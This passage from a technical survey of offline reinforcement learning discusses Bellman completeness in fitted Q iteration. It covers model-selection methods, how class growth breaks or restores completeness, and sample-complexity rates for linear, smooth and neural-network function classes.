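2. For each larger class, fit a function g_h at every step to the labels r + max_a′ f_{h+1}(s′, a′).
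3. Compare the losses of g_h and f_h on the validation set, with those same labels.
4. If some g_h beats f_h by more than a tolerance, discard F^(k) and go back to line 1 with the next class. Otherwise return the greedy policy of f.

The label variance is the same for f_h and g_h, so it cancels in the comparison. The tolerance is on the order of the log-size divided by n. A cruder test whose tolerance shrinks only like 1/√n would give a policy loss of order n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2).

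Suppose F^(k*) is the smallest complete class in the sequence. Because the classes are nested, it contains every function in a smaller class F^(k), and by completeness it also contains their backups. So if F^(k) fits its own targets badly, the algorithm will detect this when it compares F^(k) with F^(k*). Once the algorithm reaches F^(k*), no larger class can fit the targets noticeably better, so it stops there. Some larger classes may be incomplete, but this does not matter because the algorithm never runs FQI with them.

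The guarantee assumes independent records, a finite concentrability coefficient C and the existence of a complete class in the sequence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy loss is at most a constant times

√( C H³ ( ln |F^(k*)| + ln(M²H/δ) ) / n ).

Lee and colleagues call this an oracle inequality because, up to constants and logarithmic factors, it matches what FQI would achieve if one knew the right class in advance. The larger classes affect the bound only through the logarithm of how many there are.

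If no class in the sequence is complete, the bound uses a different error. The global completeness error ξ_k takes its targets from the largest class F^(M) and its fits from F^(k). The policy loss is then at most a constant times the smallest value, over k, of

√( C H ξ_k ) + √( C H³ ( ln |F^(k)| + ln(M²H/δ) ) / n ).

Holding the targets fixed restores the familiar trade-off, since ξ_k cannot increase as the class grows. In the three-state process, ξ_k is 2/9, 1/6 and 0 (last column of the table). However, ξ_k may be much larger than the class's own completeness error. For example, the one-cell class is complete but has the largest ξ_k of the three. Lee and colleagues leave open whether a selection method could achieve the same bound with each class's own completeness error in place of ξ_k.

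These results require the classes to be nested. Lee and colleagues describe a family of three-step problems and two classes, each with a single function per step. In every problem, one of the two classes is complete. Even so, any algorithm needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, to bring the policy loss below a fixed constant. Merging the two classes would work in supervised learning, but here the merged class may not be complete, because it also contains the wrong function, whose backup may lie outside it. Neural networks of increasing width are nested, since a wide network can reproduce a narrow one, but a network and an ensemble of trees usually are not.

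Lee and colleagues tested ModBE with DQN on two simple simulated control tasks, choosing among two-layer networks with 10 to 50,000 hidden units. On CartPole, both ModBE and the held-out loss matched the best network size. On MountainCar, ModBE did better, but neither method consistently matched the best size. The held-out loss should have worked there, because the transitions are deterministic and add no variance. They suspect that imperfect optimization made it unreliable. They also set ModBE's tolerance by a rule of thumb, so the experiments support the idea of the test more than its exact form.

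### Selecting among finished value functions

More recent work evaluates a fixed policy π by selecting among value functions instead of function classes. The candidates Q_1, …, Q_m are estimates of the policy's value function Q^π and might come from fitted Q evaluation with different networks. Jiang and Xie note that the standard methods fail even when there are only two candidates and one of them equals Q^π, because these methods need another function class that contains the candidates' Bellman backups.

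Xie and Jiang's BVFT (2021) avoids this problem by rounding the values of two candidate functions to a grid and grouping state-action pairs with the same two rounded values into cells. The functions that are constant on each cell include close approximations to both candidates. For such classes, realizability can replace completeness, but the data must also cover the process formed by pooling the state-action pairs in each cell. The number of samples needed for accuracy ε̄ grows like 1/ε̄⁴.

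Liu and colleagues reduce this to 1/ε̄² with LSTD-Tournament. It gives each candidate the score

max_k | E[ Q_k(s, a) · ( Q_i(s, a) − r − γ Q_i(s′, π) ) ] |,

where Q_i(s′, π) is the average of Q_i over the policy's actions in s′. For the true Q^π, the term in parentheses averages to zero at every state and action, so the score is zero whatever the weights Q_k are. Nothing in the score is squared, so the variance of the labels does not bias it. The guarantee assumes that Q^π is among the candidates, and that a two-by-two matrix formed from Q^π and each other candidate is safely invertible. A near-duplicate of Q^π makes this matrix almost singular and the bound very large. Adding a candidate can therefore weaken this guarantee too, even though the method does not rely on completeness.

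Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, replace the weights Q_k by the differences Q_i − Q_k and subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the difference. Their guarantee tolerates near-duplicates and does not require any candidate to be exact. It requires a constant κ > 0 such that, for the difference d between any candidate and the best one,

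| E[ d(s, a) · ( d(s, a) − γ d(s′, π) ) ] | ≥ κ E[ d(s, a)² ].

The condition holds with κ = 1 − γ if the data come from the stationary distribution of π, but it may fail for other data. When it holds, the selected function's root-mean-square error is at most the best candidate's error, plus 2/κ times the best candidate's root-mean-square Bellman error, plus a sampling term that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. A second version of the method does not need the condition because it reweights the data to match the policy's visits, but it has to estimate those weights.

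On 60 settings of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the unweighted method's average error in the policy's value was 1.78, compared with 2.46 for the better variant of LSTD-Tournament and 6.75 for selection by held-out squared loss. With poor data coverage, the errors were 5.26, 6.50 and 12.02, respectively. On a broader benchmark of 220 settings, both tournament methods had errors of about 0.6 times the range of policy values, compared with 0.73 for the held-out loss. Errors that large make policy rankings unreliable, though poor candidates may cause them as much as poor selection does.

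To choose a class for FQI in this way, a designer would train a policy with each class, fit several value functions to each policy, select one value function per policy, and keep the policy with the highest estimated value. The selection step requires a good candidate for every policy but not completeness. However, if the candidates come from fitted Q evaluation, the standard guarantee of their quality assumes completeness under the Bellman operator of the policy being evaluated.

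## How restoring completeness enlarges the earlier classes

In the clinic example, adding blood pressure to the second-visit class broke completeness, and adding it to the first-visit class restored it. The repair stopped there only because no visit came before the first. In a longer process, the additions continue backward. Duan and colleagues point out that after adding a new function to F_h, the designer must add approximations of its backup to F_{h−1}, then approximations of the backups of those functions to F_{h−2}, and so on down to F_1. They warn that the class may become "exceedingly large".

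The final size of the enlarged class depends on what the designer knows about the Bellman operator. A designer who knows the operator exactly adds one function per step. One who has only a list of possible models must add a backup for every model on the list. A designer who wants to stay within a standard family, such as neural networks of a given width, can't add functions one at a time and may have to move to a much larger family.

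### A known operator

Suppose the designer starts with a list of N functions for each step and knows every T_h. Let F_h contain the list for step h and the backups of all the functions in F_{h+1}. Then

|F_h| ≤ N + |F_{h+1}|, with |F_{H+1}| = 1.

For H = 10 and N = 100, F_10 has at most 101 functions, F_9 has at most 201, and F_1 has at most 1,001. Adding one function to the list for step 10 also adds one to each of the nine earlier classes. The growth is additive, and the log-size of the largest class is only 6.9 at most, compared with 4.6 for the original list.

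The same holds for infinite classes if covering numbers replace counts, because a backup never increases the largest difference between two functions. If every member of F_{h+1} is within 0.1 of one of 500 functions at all states and actions, then every backup is within 0.1 of one of those functions' 500 backups. The covering number of the set of backups is therefore no larger than that of F_{h+1}, and covering numbers add up over the steps as the counts did.

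This argument has to measure distance by the largest difference, because a backup can increase the mean squared distance under the data distribution. In the clinic, consider one second-visit function that is zero everywhere and another that differs only by giving the value 1 to improved patients whose doctor waits. Those patients make up 5 per cent of the second-visit records, so the mean squared distance between the functions is 0.05. Their backups differ by 0.7 for patients treated at the first visit and by 0.4 for the others. If half the first-visit patients received treatment, the mean squared distance between the backups is 0.325. A cover fine enough for the data at one step may therefore be too coarse one step earlier.

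A designer who knows the Bellman operator could compute Q* directly and would not need to learn it. Still, the calculation shows that following a function backward through the steps adds very little to the earlier classes. The classes become large because the designer does not know which backup to add.

### A list of possible models

Now suppose the designer knows only that the process is one of the models in a set M. Each model m in the set specifies rewards and transition probabilities, and so has its own operator T_{h,m}. Since any of them might be the true one, F_h must contain the backup of every function in F_{h+1} under every model:

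|F_h| ≤ N + |M| |F_{h+1}|.

The growth is now multiplicative. One new function in F_4 requires up to |M| new functions in F_3, |M|² in F_2 and |M|³ in F_1. With H = 10 and N = 100, the recursion gives these upper limits:

| Step | Functions with 1 model | Log-size | Functions with 1,000 models | Log-size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 4.6 | 1,100 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 201 | 5.3 | 1.1 × 10^6 | 13.9 |
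| 5 | 601 | 6.4 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 1,001 | 6.9 | 1.1 × 10^30 | 69.2 |

Most of these functions mix models. F_9, for example, contains functions built by taking last-step rewards from one model and backing them up one step with another, although the true process follows a single model. The designer can't leave these mixtures out. Building a separate complete class of 1,001 functions for each of the thousand models and merging them would give about a million functions, with a log-size of only 13.8. However, the merged class would not be complete, because it would include functions built for the wrong models, and the backups of those functions under the true model are mixtures that it lacks.

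Increasing the number of models from one to a thousand makes the first class about 10^27 times as large, but its log-size only ten times as large. The number of records needed grows with the log-size, so the increase in data is moderate. Each step adds about ln |M| to the log-size, so the log-size is roughly proportional to the horizon.

Jiang and Xie make this point for the discounted setting, where a single class F is used in every round. They start with any class and repeatedly add the backups of all its members under all the models in M, on the order of 1/(1 − γ) times, which is the effective horizon. They call the resulting growth a "mild blow-up". They state the construction for the operator of a fixed policy, but it also works with the maximum over actions.

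The class it produces is only approximately complete, because no further repetition adds the backups of the newest functions. Discounting keeps the resulting error small. After K repetitions, each of the newest functions is the result of applying K backups to some original function f_0. Backing it up once more gives K + 1 backups of f_0, which the class can approximate with the K backups of f_0 it already contains. The two differ by at most γ^K V, where V is the range of the values, because f_0 and its first backup differ by at most V and each of the K remaining backups shrinks that difference by the factor γ.

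With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, V is 10, and 44 repetitions bring the difference below 0.1, which keeps the completeness error below 0.01. With 100 original functions and a thousand models, the log-size is at most 309, compared with 4.6 for the original list. This is far larger but still manageable with a large dataset.

These are upper bounds, because many of the backups may coincide. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* contains an extreme case.

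The process in this 2026 paper has three steps, and its function class contains two functions for the first step, one for the middle step and two for the last. The two last-step functions disagree about which action is best, but each gives its own best action the value 1 in every state. The middle step has no reward, so the backup of either function is 1 everywhere, whatever the transition probabilities. The backup of this constant function is the first-step reward plus 1, which takes only two forms across all the models. Five functions are enough for these backups under every model in the set because a backup uses only the best action's value at the next step, which is the same for both last-step functions.

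### When the growth is not mild

The construction starts from a set of models that contains the true one. Mao and colleagues show that a designer with such a set can derive from it a class that satisfies any of the usual assumptions about value functions, so they rank having the set as the strongest assumption of all. Methods with guarantees already exist for learning directly from a set of models, as they also note, so someone who has the set may not need FQI.

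Without prior knowledge, the set of models can be so large that the construction is pointless. For a process with 1,000 states and two actions, an unrestricted model has 2,000 transition distributions, each with 999 free probabilities. Even if each probability could take only two values, ln |M| would be about 1.4 million, and the construction would add that much at every step. The class of all functions on the same states and actions is trivially complete, and its log-size is only about 9,200 when values lie on a grid of 100 points.

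Mao and colleagues give a more pessimistic estimate for general-purpose approximators. Suppose that approximating a single unknown target takes a class of exp(C) functions, which has log-size C. Under completeness, the backup of each of those functions becomes a new target. They estimate that approximating all of these targets takes a class of exp(exp(C)) functions, which has log-size exp(C). For C = 10, the log-size would rise from 10 to about 22,000. This is a rough count, not a theorem, and it doesn't apply to every approximator. A class that can approximate every function of a certain smoothness also approximates all the backups that are equally smooth, however many there are. The estimate is more plausible when backups are less smooth than the functions they come from.

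An infinite set of models causes no difficulty if a finite grid can approximate it. Suppose the clinic's designer knows everything except the two probabilities of improvement. A grid with spacing 0.01 gives 101² = 10,201 models, and one of them has both probabilities within 0.005 of the truth. Since second-visit values lie between 0 and 1, the backup under this model is within 0.005 of the true backup, so the completeness error is at most 0.005² = 0.000025. The logarithm of the number of models is 9.2, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of unknown parameters. If no finite grid approximates the models, the construction gives no finite class.

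Computation is a separate obstacle. Least squares over linear functions means solving a system of equations, but a class of arbitrary backups has no such structure. A computer that checked a billion functions per second would need about 35 trillion years to check all 1.1 × 10^30 in the table. Even evaluating one function at a single state and action can take a lot of computation, since it may involve averaging over ten layers of next states. Because the log-size is small, a moderate dataset could contain enough information to identify a good function in the class, but that doesn't provide a practical way to find one.

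### Backups that outgrow a standard family

Designers usually choose a standard family large enough to represent the functions they expect, rather than building a class by listing backups. The family also contains many functions that are not backups, and its log-size can grow much faster than the set of backups does.

A process on the interval from 0 to 1, with no choices and no rewards, illustrates this. It moves from state s to 2s mod 1, the fractional part of 2s. The backup of a function f is f(2s mod 1), whose graph is two copies of the graph of f, each squeezed to half its width. If f has k straight pieces, its backup generally has 2k.

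Each step back doubles the number of pieces again, so ten steps multiply it by 1,024. If the class at one step contains all functions with up to four pieces, the class ten steps earlier needs functions with up to 4,096. The number of parameters needed to describe a function is proportional to its number of pieces, so the log-size of the family also grows about 1,024-fold. Yet the covering number of the backups is no larger than that of the original functions, because a single known operator produces them all. A designer who knew the doubling rule could store the original f and apply the rule ten times, whereas a general family of piecewise-linear functions has to represent every piece separately.

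The same applies to some neural networks. Their usual building block is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a neuron that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that a two-layer ReLU network with one input and d hidden neurons has at most d + 1 linear pieces, so it needs at least 4,095 neurons to represent a function with 4,096 pieces. With L layers of d neurons, the limit rises to (d + 1)^L, which reaches 4,096 with six layers of three neurons each. Counting pieces thus shows that narrow two-layer networks cannot represent such a function, but it does not rule out narrow networks with many layers.

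### Simple dynamics with a complicated Q*

In the doubling example, the complicated backups come from functions the designer chose to include, and Q* is zero. Dong and colleagues construct a process in which Q* itself is complicated, although the dynamics have at most three linear pieces per action.

The state s is again a number between 0 and 1. The first action moves s to 2s mod 1, and the second moves it to 2s + 2^(−H) mod 1, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. The reward is 1 if s is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for the second action.

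In binary, doubling a number shifts its digits one place to the left, and the reward depends on the first digit. Apart from carries, the second action also flips the digit that has just moved into place H. For example, if H = 4 and s = 0.25 (0.01000 in binary), the first action leads to 0.1000 and the second to 0.1001. The extra 1 then moves one place left per step and produces a reward when it reaches the first place. The optimal policy therefore takes the second action exactly when digit H + 1 of the current state is 0.

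That digit alternates between 0 and 1 on 2^(H+1) successive intervals, so the optimal policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, or 2,048 for H = 10. The optimal value function is a fractal, with detail at every scale.

Dong and colleagues prove that simpler functions can't lead to good decisions here. For a long enough horizon, any piecewise-linear policy that earns at least 92 per cent of the optimal reward has at least on the order of exp(cH)/H pieces, for some constant c > 0. With two actions, a greedy policy has at most twice as many pieces as the value function behind it, so the value function needs exponentially many too. Networks with a fixed number of layers can represent such a value function only if their width grows faster than any polynomial in H.

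The proof uses intervals of length 2^(−H). Digit H + 1 is 0 on one half of each interval and 1 on the other. A policy with few pieces takes a constant action on nearly all these intervals, so it is wrong on half of each of them. Each mistake can lose a reward H steps later, which has a discounted value of γ^H, or about 0.37 for large H. The policy also can't steer the process toward the few intervals where it does well, because doubling keeps the states spread almost evenly.

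This theorem is about approximating Q*, but it also limits complete classes, because they must contain functions arbitrarily close to Q*. The result doesn't depend on the jumps in the dynamics, since a variant with five actions and continuous dynamics gives a similar lower bound for policies that earn 99 per cent of the optimal reward.

A sufficiently wide network does not solve the problem by itself. Dong and colleagues also consider a learner that receives the exact value of Q* at every state it visits and fits an infinitely wide two-layer network to these values, choosing the solution with the smallest weights. With n data points, that solution has at most 32n + 1 active neurons, so it has too few pieces unless n is exponentially large in H. This learner never fits a backup of its own estimate, so the need for exponentially many data points comes entirely from the shape of Q*.

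### How often this happens

To find out whether such processes are rare, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random ones with a horizon of 10, two actions, a reward equal to s, and piecewise-linear dynamics with at most four pieces. The optimal policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6 per cent of them. When they used a second method, designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, the optimal policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7 per cent of cases. Complicated optimal policies therefore occur outside one special construction, though how often they do depends heavily on how the processes are generated.

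They then trained DQN on one process from the second group, whose optimal policy has 765 pieces and whose Q* has about 40,000. Even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million episodes, DQN did not find a near-optimal policy. Dong and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of expressive power. A two-layer network of that width can't represent Q* exactly, but it has more than enough pieces for a function whose greedy policy is optimal. DQN regresses on backups rather than searching directly for such a function, and the backups may be far more complicated than the policy requires. Poor optimization could also have contributed.

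A planner with a learned model of the dynamics can try sequences of k actions and use the learned value function only for the state at the end. In effect, it calculates k backups when it makes a decision, so the network doesn't have to store them. In the binary-digit process, this reduces the number of pieces the value function needs by a factor of 2^k. In the random process, a planner that looked three steps ahead achieved a near-optimal reward with DQN's value function. Looking further ahead requires more computation at decision time, since the number of action sequences doubles with every additional step.

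A network can also imitate repeated backups internally, with one layer per step. Such a network can represent Q* compactly, but Dong and colleagues found it hard to train even on their small example. The model-based construction has the same search problem, but practitioners might encounter it in this form.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to realistic tasks. Dong and colleagues looked at several simulated robotics problems, including a humanoid and a hand that turns a cube, and found none whose Q* appeared too complex for a sufficiently large network to represent. With enough samples, a standard algorithm matched the best known performance, and planning ahead did not improve on it. They suggest that the size of the weights may be a better measure of complexity than the number of neurons. The dynamics can also be more complicated than Q*, for instance when much of the state has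 no effect on the reward.

### A simple Q* that still needs a wide network

A small network may represent Q* exactly and still be far from complete. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues prove this in *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2024) for a family of deterministic processes with 3u + 3 states and two actions, where u sets the size. A two-layer ReLU network can represent Q* with two hidden neurons, but it needs at least (u − 2)/2 to be complete as well. With u = 160, the process has 483 states, and the network needs at least 79 hidden neurons instead of 2.

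The difference comes from the rewards. Under the first action, Q* falls in a straight line as the state number increases, until it reaches zero. The reward for that action zigzags over the states from u + 1 to 2u. Rewards at odd-numbered states are slightly below the line through the rewards at even-numbered states, but the odd-numbered states lead to a state whose future value is higher by exactly the same amount. These differences cancel in Q*, but not in the backup of the zero function, which is just the reward. Setting any network's weights to zero gives the zero function, so completeness requires the class to contain the zigzag.

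The lower bound follows from counting bends. Along the zigzag, the slope changes at each of u − 2 successive points. A ReLU neuron bends only once, and the bend affects the slope change at no more than two of these points, even if it falls between two whole numbers. With m neurons, the slope can change at no more than 2m points, so 2m must be at least u − 2.

About 6u neurons are enough to represent every function on the states and actions, which makes the class trivially complete. The lower bound is therefore within a factor of about 12 of this width. For this family of networks, completeness requires a network nearly as large as one that stores a separate value for every state and action.

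A list of functions would be a much smaller complete class. With a known operator, the designer could start from the zero function and add its backup, the backup of that, and so on. The decision process ends after at most 3u + 3 steps, so the sequence reaches Q* within that many backups and then stops changing. For u = 160, this gives a complete class of at most 484 functions, with a log-size of 6.2. The smallest network that the bound allows has 79 neurons and 317 weights. Haußmann and colleagues' estimate implies that the class of networks with that many weights has a log-size on the order of 317 ln n, or about 2,900 for 10,000 records.

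The bound depends on using one network to fit the states from all steps together, as is usual in deep reinforcement learning. The process always starts in state 0, and at any step it can be in one of at most three states. If FQI used a separate class and separate records for each step, it would have to fit at most six state-action pairs at a time, and a few neurons would be enough.

Zhou and colleagues also ran Q-learning on these processes, with ten values of u between 16 and 160 and networks of up to 4u neurons. None of the networks did better than a policy that always takes the first action. The widest networks had more than eight times as many neurons as the lower bound, so width alone doesn't explain this result. The wider networks may still have been incomplete, or the training may have failed for other reasons. A method without backups, which predicts actions from the state and the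 reward still to come, found the optimal policy every time with 16 neurons. However, it relied on data in which three quarters of the episodes came from the optimal policy.

In a simulated maze, Zhou and colleagues compared the same method with conservative Q-learning, a variant that discourages actions missing from the data. As layer width rose from 64 to 512, conservative Q-learning's average return increased from 11.5 to 37.8, but it fell to 23 at a width of 1,024. The other method's average returns were between 89.6 and 113. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to incompleteness, but they measured returns, not the completeness error, and the two methods differ in more than their use of backups.

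## When larger classes do come close to completeness

Adding functions breaks completeness when it adds targets that the class can't fit. In some processes the supply of new targets runs out, because the backup of every bounded function lies in one fixed set Z_h, whatever class the function comes from. The completeness error at step h then has a ceiling:

sup_{f ∈ F_{h+1}} inf_{g ∈ F_h} ‖ g − T_h f ‖² ≤ sup_{z ∈ Z_h} inf_{g ∈ F_h} ‖ g − z ‖²

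F_{h+1} does not appear on the right-hand side, so enlarging it does not change the upper bound. Enlarging F_h can lower the bound but cannot raise it, as in ordinary regression.

The error itself may still rise and fall below the ceiling, as it does in the three-state process.

The set of all functions always qualifies as Z_h, but only an enormous function class approximates it well. The upper bound is useful when the process's Bellman backups all lie in a much smaller set.

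### Linear and low-rank processes

Suppose the designer knows d features of each state-action pair, collected in a vector φ(s, a), and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h and P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ_h(s′)

Here θ_h is a vector of d numbers, and μ_h(s′) is another such vector for each next state. Jamieson, in *Linear Function Approximation*, another of his University of Washington lectures, attributes this model, the linear MDP, to Jin and colleagues (2020). Take any bounded function f and write v(s′) for its best value at s′. Then

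(T_h f)(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ P_h(s′ | s, a) v(s′)
= φ(s, a) · θ_h + Σ_s′ φ(s, a) · μ_h(s′) v(s′)
= φ(s, a) · ( θ_h + Σ_s′ μ_h(s′) v(s′) ).

The last bracket doesn't depend on s or a, so the backup of f is linear in the features even if f is nonlinear, such as a deep network or an ensemble of trees. The class of linear functions is therefore complete.

The clinic's first visit has this structure. Its two features are the probabilities of improving and not improving, which are (0.7, 0.3) for treatment and (0.4, 0.6) for waiting. Suppose the second-visit record also contains fifty laboratory results whose distribution depends only on whether the patient improved. The backup is still 0.7u + 0.3v for treatment and 0.4u + 0.6v for waiting, where u and v are now averages over the laboratory results. The second-visit model can grow from a small table to a large network without changing the first-visit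 class. Blood pressure broke completeness because it persists between visits, so the distribution of the next state depends on the first reading and the process needs four features.

Every finite process is linear if each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Assuming linearity is therefore restrictive only when d, the number of features, is much smaller than the number of pairs. Completeness also degrades gradually when the process is only approximately linear. If the linear approximation has an error of at most e_r in the reward and a total error of at most e in the transition probabilities, and values lie between 0 and V, then some linear function is within e_r + eV of each backup. With e_r = 0, e = 0.01 and V = 10, this distance is at most 0.1, so the completeness error, which is squared, is at most 0.01.

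Chang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation* that adding features to a given set, or replacing them with higher-order polynomials, need not lower the completeness error. In a linear MDP, this problem disappears once the set includes φ, because every backup is then linear in features the class already has. Any further features are harmless apart from the extra data they require.

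### Unknown features and limited weights

A low-rank process has the same structure, but the designer doesn't know the features and has only a list of candidate feature maps, such as the possible settings of a network's hidden layers. The natural class is the set of all linear functions of any one map on the list. If the true map φ* is on the list, this class is complete no matter how bad the other candidates are, because the Bellman backup of any function in the class is linear in φ*.

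The union also requires little extra data. With ten-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most 20, about e^60 functions are enough to come within 0.1 of every linear function of one map. Taking the union over a million maps raises the logarithm of that number from 60 to about 74.

This argument requires the whole process to be linear in φ*, which is a stronger condition than completeness of the class of linear functions of φ*. In the three-state process, the one-cell map gives a complete class, but adding the map that separates s1 from the other two states to the list raises the error to 1/6 again. Adding a third map, which puts s1 and s2 in one cell and s3 in another, reduces the error to zero because every backup in this process has the form (a, a, b). Chang and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare their method with fitted Q evaluation.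 Having a map with a complete class on the list doesn't guarantee a small error for the union, which is the class that fitted Q evaluation would use.

Analyses usually also bound the length of the weight vector, since an unbounded class has no finite covering number, and this limit must be large enough for the class to contain the backups. Suppose θ_h has length at most 2, and the lengths of the vectors μ_h(s′) sum to at most 2 over next states. If the weights at step h + 1 have length at most W, the values at that step can reach W, and the backup's weights can have length 2(1 + W). Over ten steps, the required limit grows from 2 at the last step to 2,046 at the first. Clipping each function to the range of values possible at its step avoids this growth. The limit at step h is then 2(1 + H − h), which is 20 at the first step. Clipping removes no backup because the backups already lie within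 the possible range.

In the discounted setting, using the same limit on weight-vector length in every round can make a class incomplete, even if it would contain every function without the limit. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state process, both states lead to the second and all rewards are zero. If each state has its own feature and the limit is W, the class contains the function (0, W). With γ = 0.9, the backup of that function is (0.9W, 0.9W), whose weight vector has length 1.27W and so exceeds the limit.

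Chang and colleagues give a test for the case of a fixed policy. Let M be the matrix that turns the current features into the discounted expected features at the next step, and let ρ be the weight vector of the reward. The backup of a function with weights w has weights ρ + Mᵀw. If M stretches no vector by more than a factor m < 1, the class of functions whose weight vectors have length at most W is complete whenever W is at least ‖ρ‖/(1 − m). With ‖ρ‖ = 1 and m = 0.9, W = 10 is enough. They also prove a partial converse. If the data cover all directions of the features and the class is complete for some W, then M stretches no vector by a factor above 1. In the two-state example the factor is 1.27, so no limit on the length works. Limiting each value separately does work there, because the backup never increases the largest value.

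### Smooth processes

Munos and Szepesvári obtain a fixed target set from smoothness. They assume that for all states s and t and every action a,

| r(s, a) − r(t, a) | ≤ L_r ‖s − t‖^α and ‖ P(· | s, a) − P(· | t, a) ‖ ≤ L_P ‖s − t‖^α.

The second distance is the total variation norm, which adds up the absolute differences in probability over all next states. With α = 1, the conditions say that rewards and transition probabilities change at a limited rate as the state changes. Now take any function V of the state with values between −V_max and V_max. Moving from s to t changes the expected reward by at most L_r ‖s − t‖^α. It changes the expected value of V at the next state by at most V_max L_P ‖s − t‖^α. Taking the maximum over actions can't increase these differences, so

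| (TV)(s) − (TV)(t) | ≤ (L_r + γ V_max L_P) ‖s − t‖^α.

This bound depends on V only through its largest value. Even if V has jumps or many bends, its backup satisfies the same limit L = L_r + γ V_max L_P, because averaging over the random next state smooths them out. The argument also works for action values, with the maximum moved inside the expectation.

The construction is a version of the method of sieves, in which the function class grows with the amount of data. It uses a sequence of classes F_1, F_2, … that eventually approximates every function with a limited rate of change. Polynomials of increasing degree, Fourier series and wavelets all have this property. For many such families, the nth class has approximation error of order L n^(−α), where L is the limit on the rate of change. The learner clips every function to the range from −V_max to V_max, which guarantees that all backups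 satisfy the limit L. Without clipping, a richer class could contain functions with larger values and therefore steeper backups, and the set of targets would grow again.

Munos and Szepesvári conclude that one can bring the policy loss below any desired level with any desired probability by choosing a large enough class and then enough samples. Their result assumes a bounded and closed state space, finitely many actions, a simulator, a finite concentrability coefficient, and clipped classes whose pseudo-dimension, a measure of size, grows more slowly than n. The learner doesn't need to know L_r, L_P or α. Finding the best clipped function is computationally hard even for linear classes, so Munos and Szepesvári suggest fitting first and clipping afterward.

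When backups have bounded slope, dividing the state space into smaller cells lowers the upper bound on the completeness error. Let the state be a number between 0 and 1, and suppose every backup has slope at most 5. With 50 equal cells, a function that is constant on each cell can stay within 0.05 of any backup, so the completeness error is at most 0.05² = 0.0025. Doubling the number of cells adds many more jagged functions to the class, but their backups still have slope at most 5, so the bound falls to a quarter of its previous value.

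The noise in the transitions is essential. In the process that moves from s to 2s mod 1, two nearby states always have different next states, so the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is 2 however close the states are. L_P is therefore infinite, and each backup can double the number of linear pieces. Suppose we join the ends of the interval and add uniform noise over a window of width 0.1. The backup at s becomes an average of f over that window, and if f takes values between 0 and 1, the slope of the backup is at most 2/0.1 = 20, however many pieces f has. If the window has width 0.001, the slope bound rises to 2,000, and keeping the miss below 0.05 takes 20,000 cells instead of 200.

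Smooth problems can still require many queries in high dimensions. Munos and Szepesvári cite a 1989 result of Chow and Tsitsiklis on smooth processes with d state variables. Any algorithm that guarantees an error of at most ε̄ in the optimal value function must query some process in the class on the order of 1/ε̄^d times. With six variables, halving the error takes 64 times as many queries. Part of this difficulty is unrelated to backups, because even a one-step decision problem includes ordinary regression as a special case.

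Munos and Szepesvári illustrated the trade-off with a simulated replacement problem, in which the state is a product's wear and the owner decides at each step whether to keep or replace it. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree to 100 or 1,000 states, with 10 or 100 simulated next states per action, and averaged the results over 100 runs. As the degree rose, the largest error in the value function first fell and then increased because of overfitting, as in ordinary regression. More samples reduced the overfitting. However, they measured the distance to the optimal value function, not the completeness error, so the experiment is consistent with a falling upper bound on the completeness error but does not test it directly.

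### Rates for neural networks

*A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* applies the same reasoning to ReLU networks. It assumes that the backup of every network in the class belongs to a fixed family of smooth functions, and it shows that this holds when the reward and the density of the next state are smooth functions of the current state. A function has smoothness β if, roughly, it has β bounded derivatives, with a suitable definition for fractional β. If the reward and the density both have smoothness β, with all relevant derivatives bounded by a constant c, then every backup has smoothness β with constant c(1 + V_max), regardless of the network's size.

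The rate follows from balancing two errors. A sparse network with on the order of N non-zero weights can approximate any function of r variables with smoothness β to within about N^(−β/r), so its squared approximation error is about N^(−2β/r). The squared sampling error is about N/n for n records per round. These are equal when N = n^(r/(2β+r)), which gives a root-mean-square error per round of order

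n^(−β/(2β+r)),

apart from logarithmic factors. With β = 2 and r = 4, the best N grows like the square root of n, and the error falls like n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, 10,000 records per round call for 100 weights and give an error of 0.1, while an error of 0.01 takes 100 million records and 10,000 weights.

This is the best possible rate for ordinary regression on functions of that smoothness, so repeated backups do not worsen the exponent. The rate improves if the backups have more structure, for example if each is a sum of functions of one variable. The exponent is then −β/(2β + 1) whatever the number of variables, and 10,000 records give an error of about 0.025. The analysis assumes that the learner finds the best network in the class at every round, which gradient descent may not do.

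*A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* also argues that deterministic processes can satisfy its assumption. If s′ = h(s, a) and h and the reward are smooth, the backup is built from h and a network, and every ReLU network has a bounded slope. The argument is weaker here because the bound depends on the network. Larger networks can be steeper, and the doubling process turns a slope of k into one of 2k. The rate is derived with the smoothness constants held fixed as the network grows, so a separate slope bound for each network isn't enough to establish the rate.

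Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks*, relax the smoothness requirement. They place the backups in a Besov space, which measures smoothness by how much a function changes on average under a small shift. Because a single jump affects only a few points, it raises this average less than it raises the maximum slope. They say their condition covers processes whose smoothness varies from place to place. Their analysis also allows FQI to reuse the same records in every round. With n records, the network's width grows like n^(2/5), compared with n^10 in an earlier analysis of very wide networks. For 10,000 records, these expressions are about 40 and 10^40.

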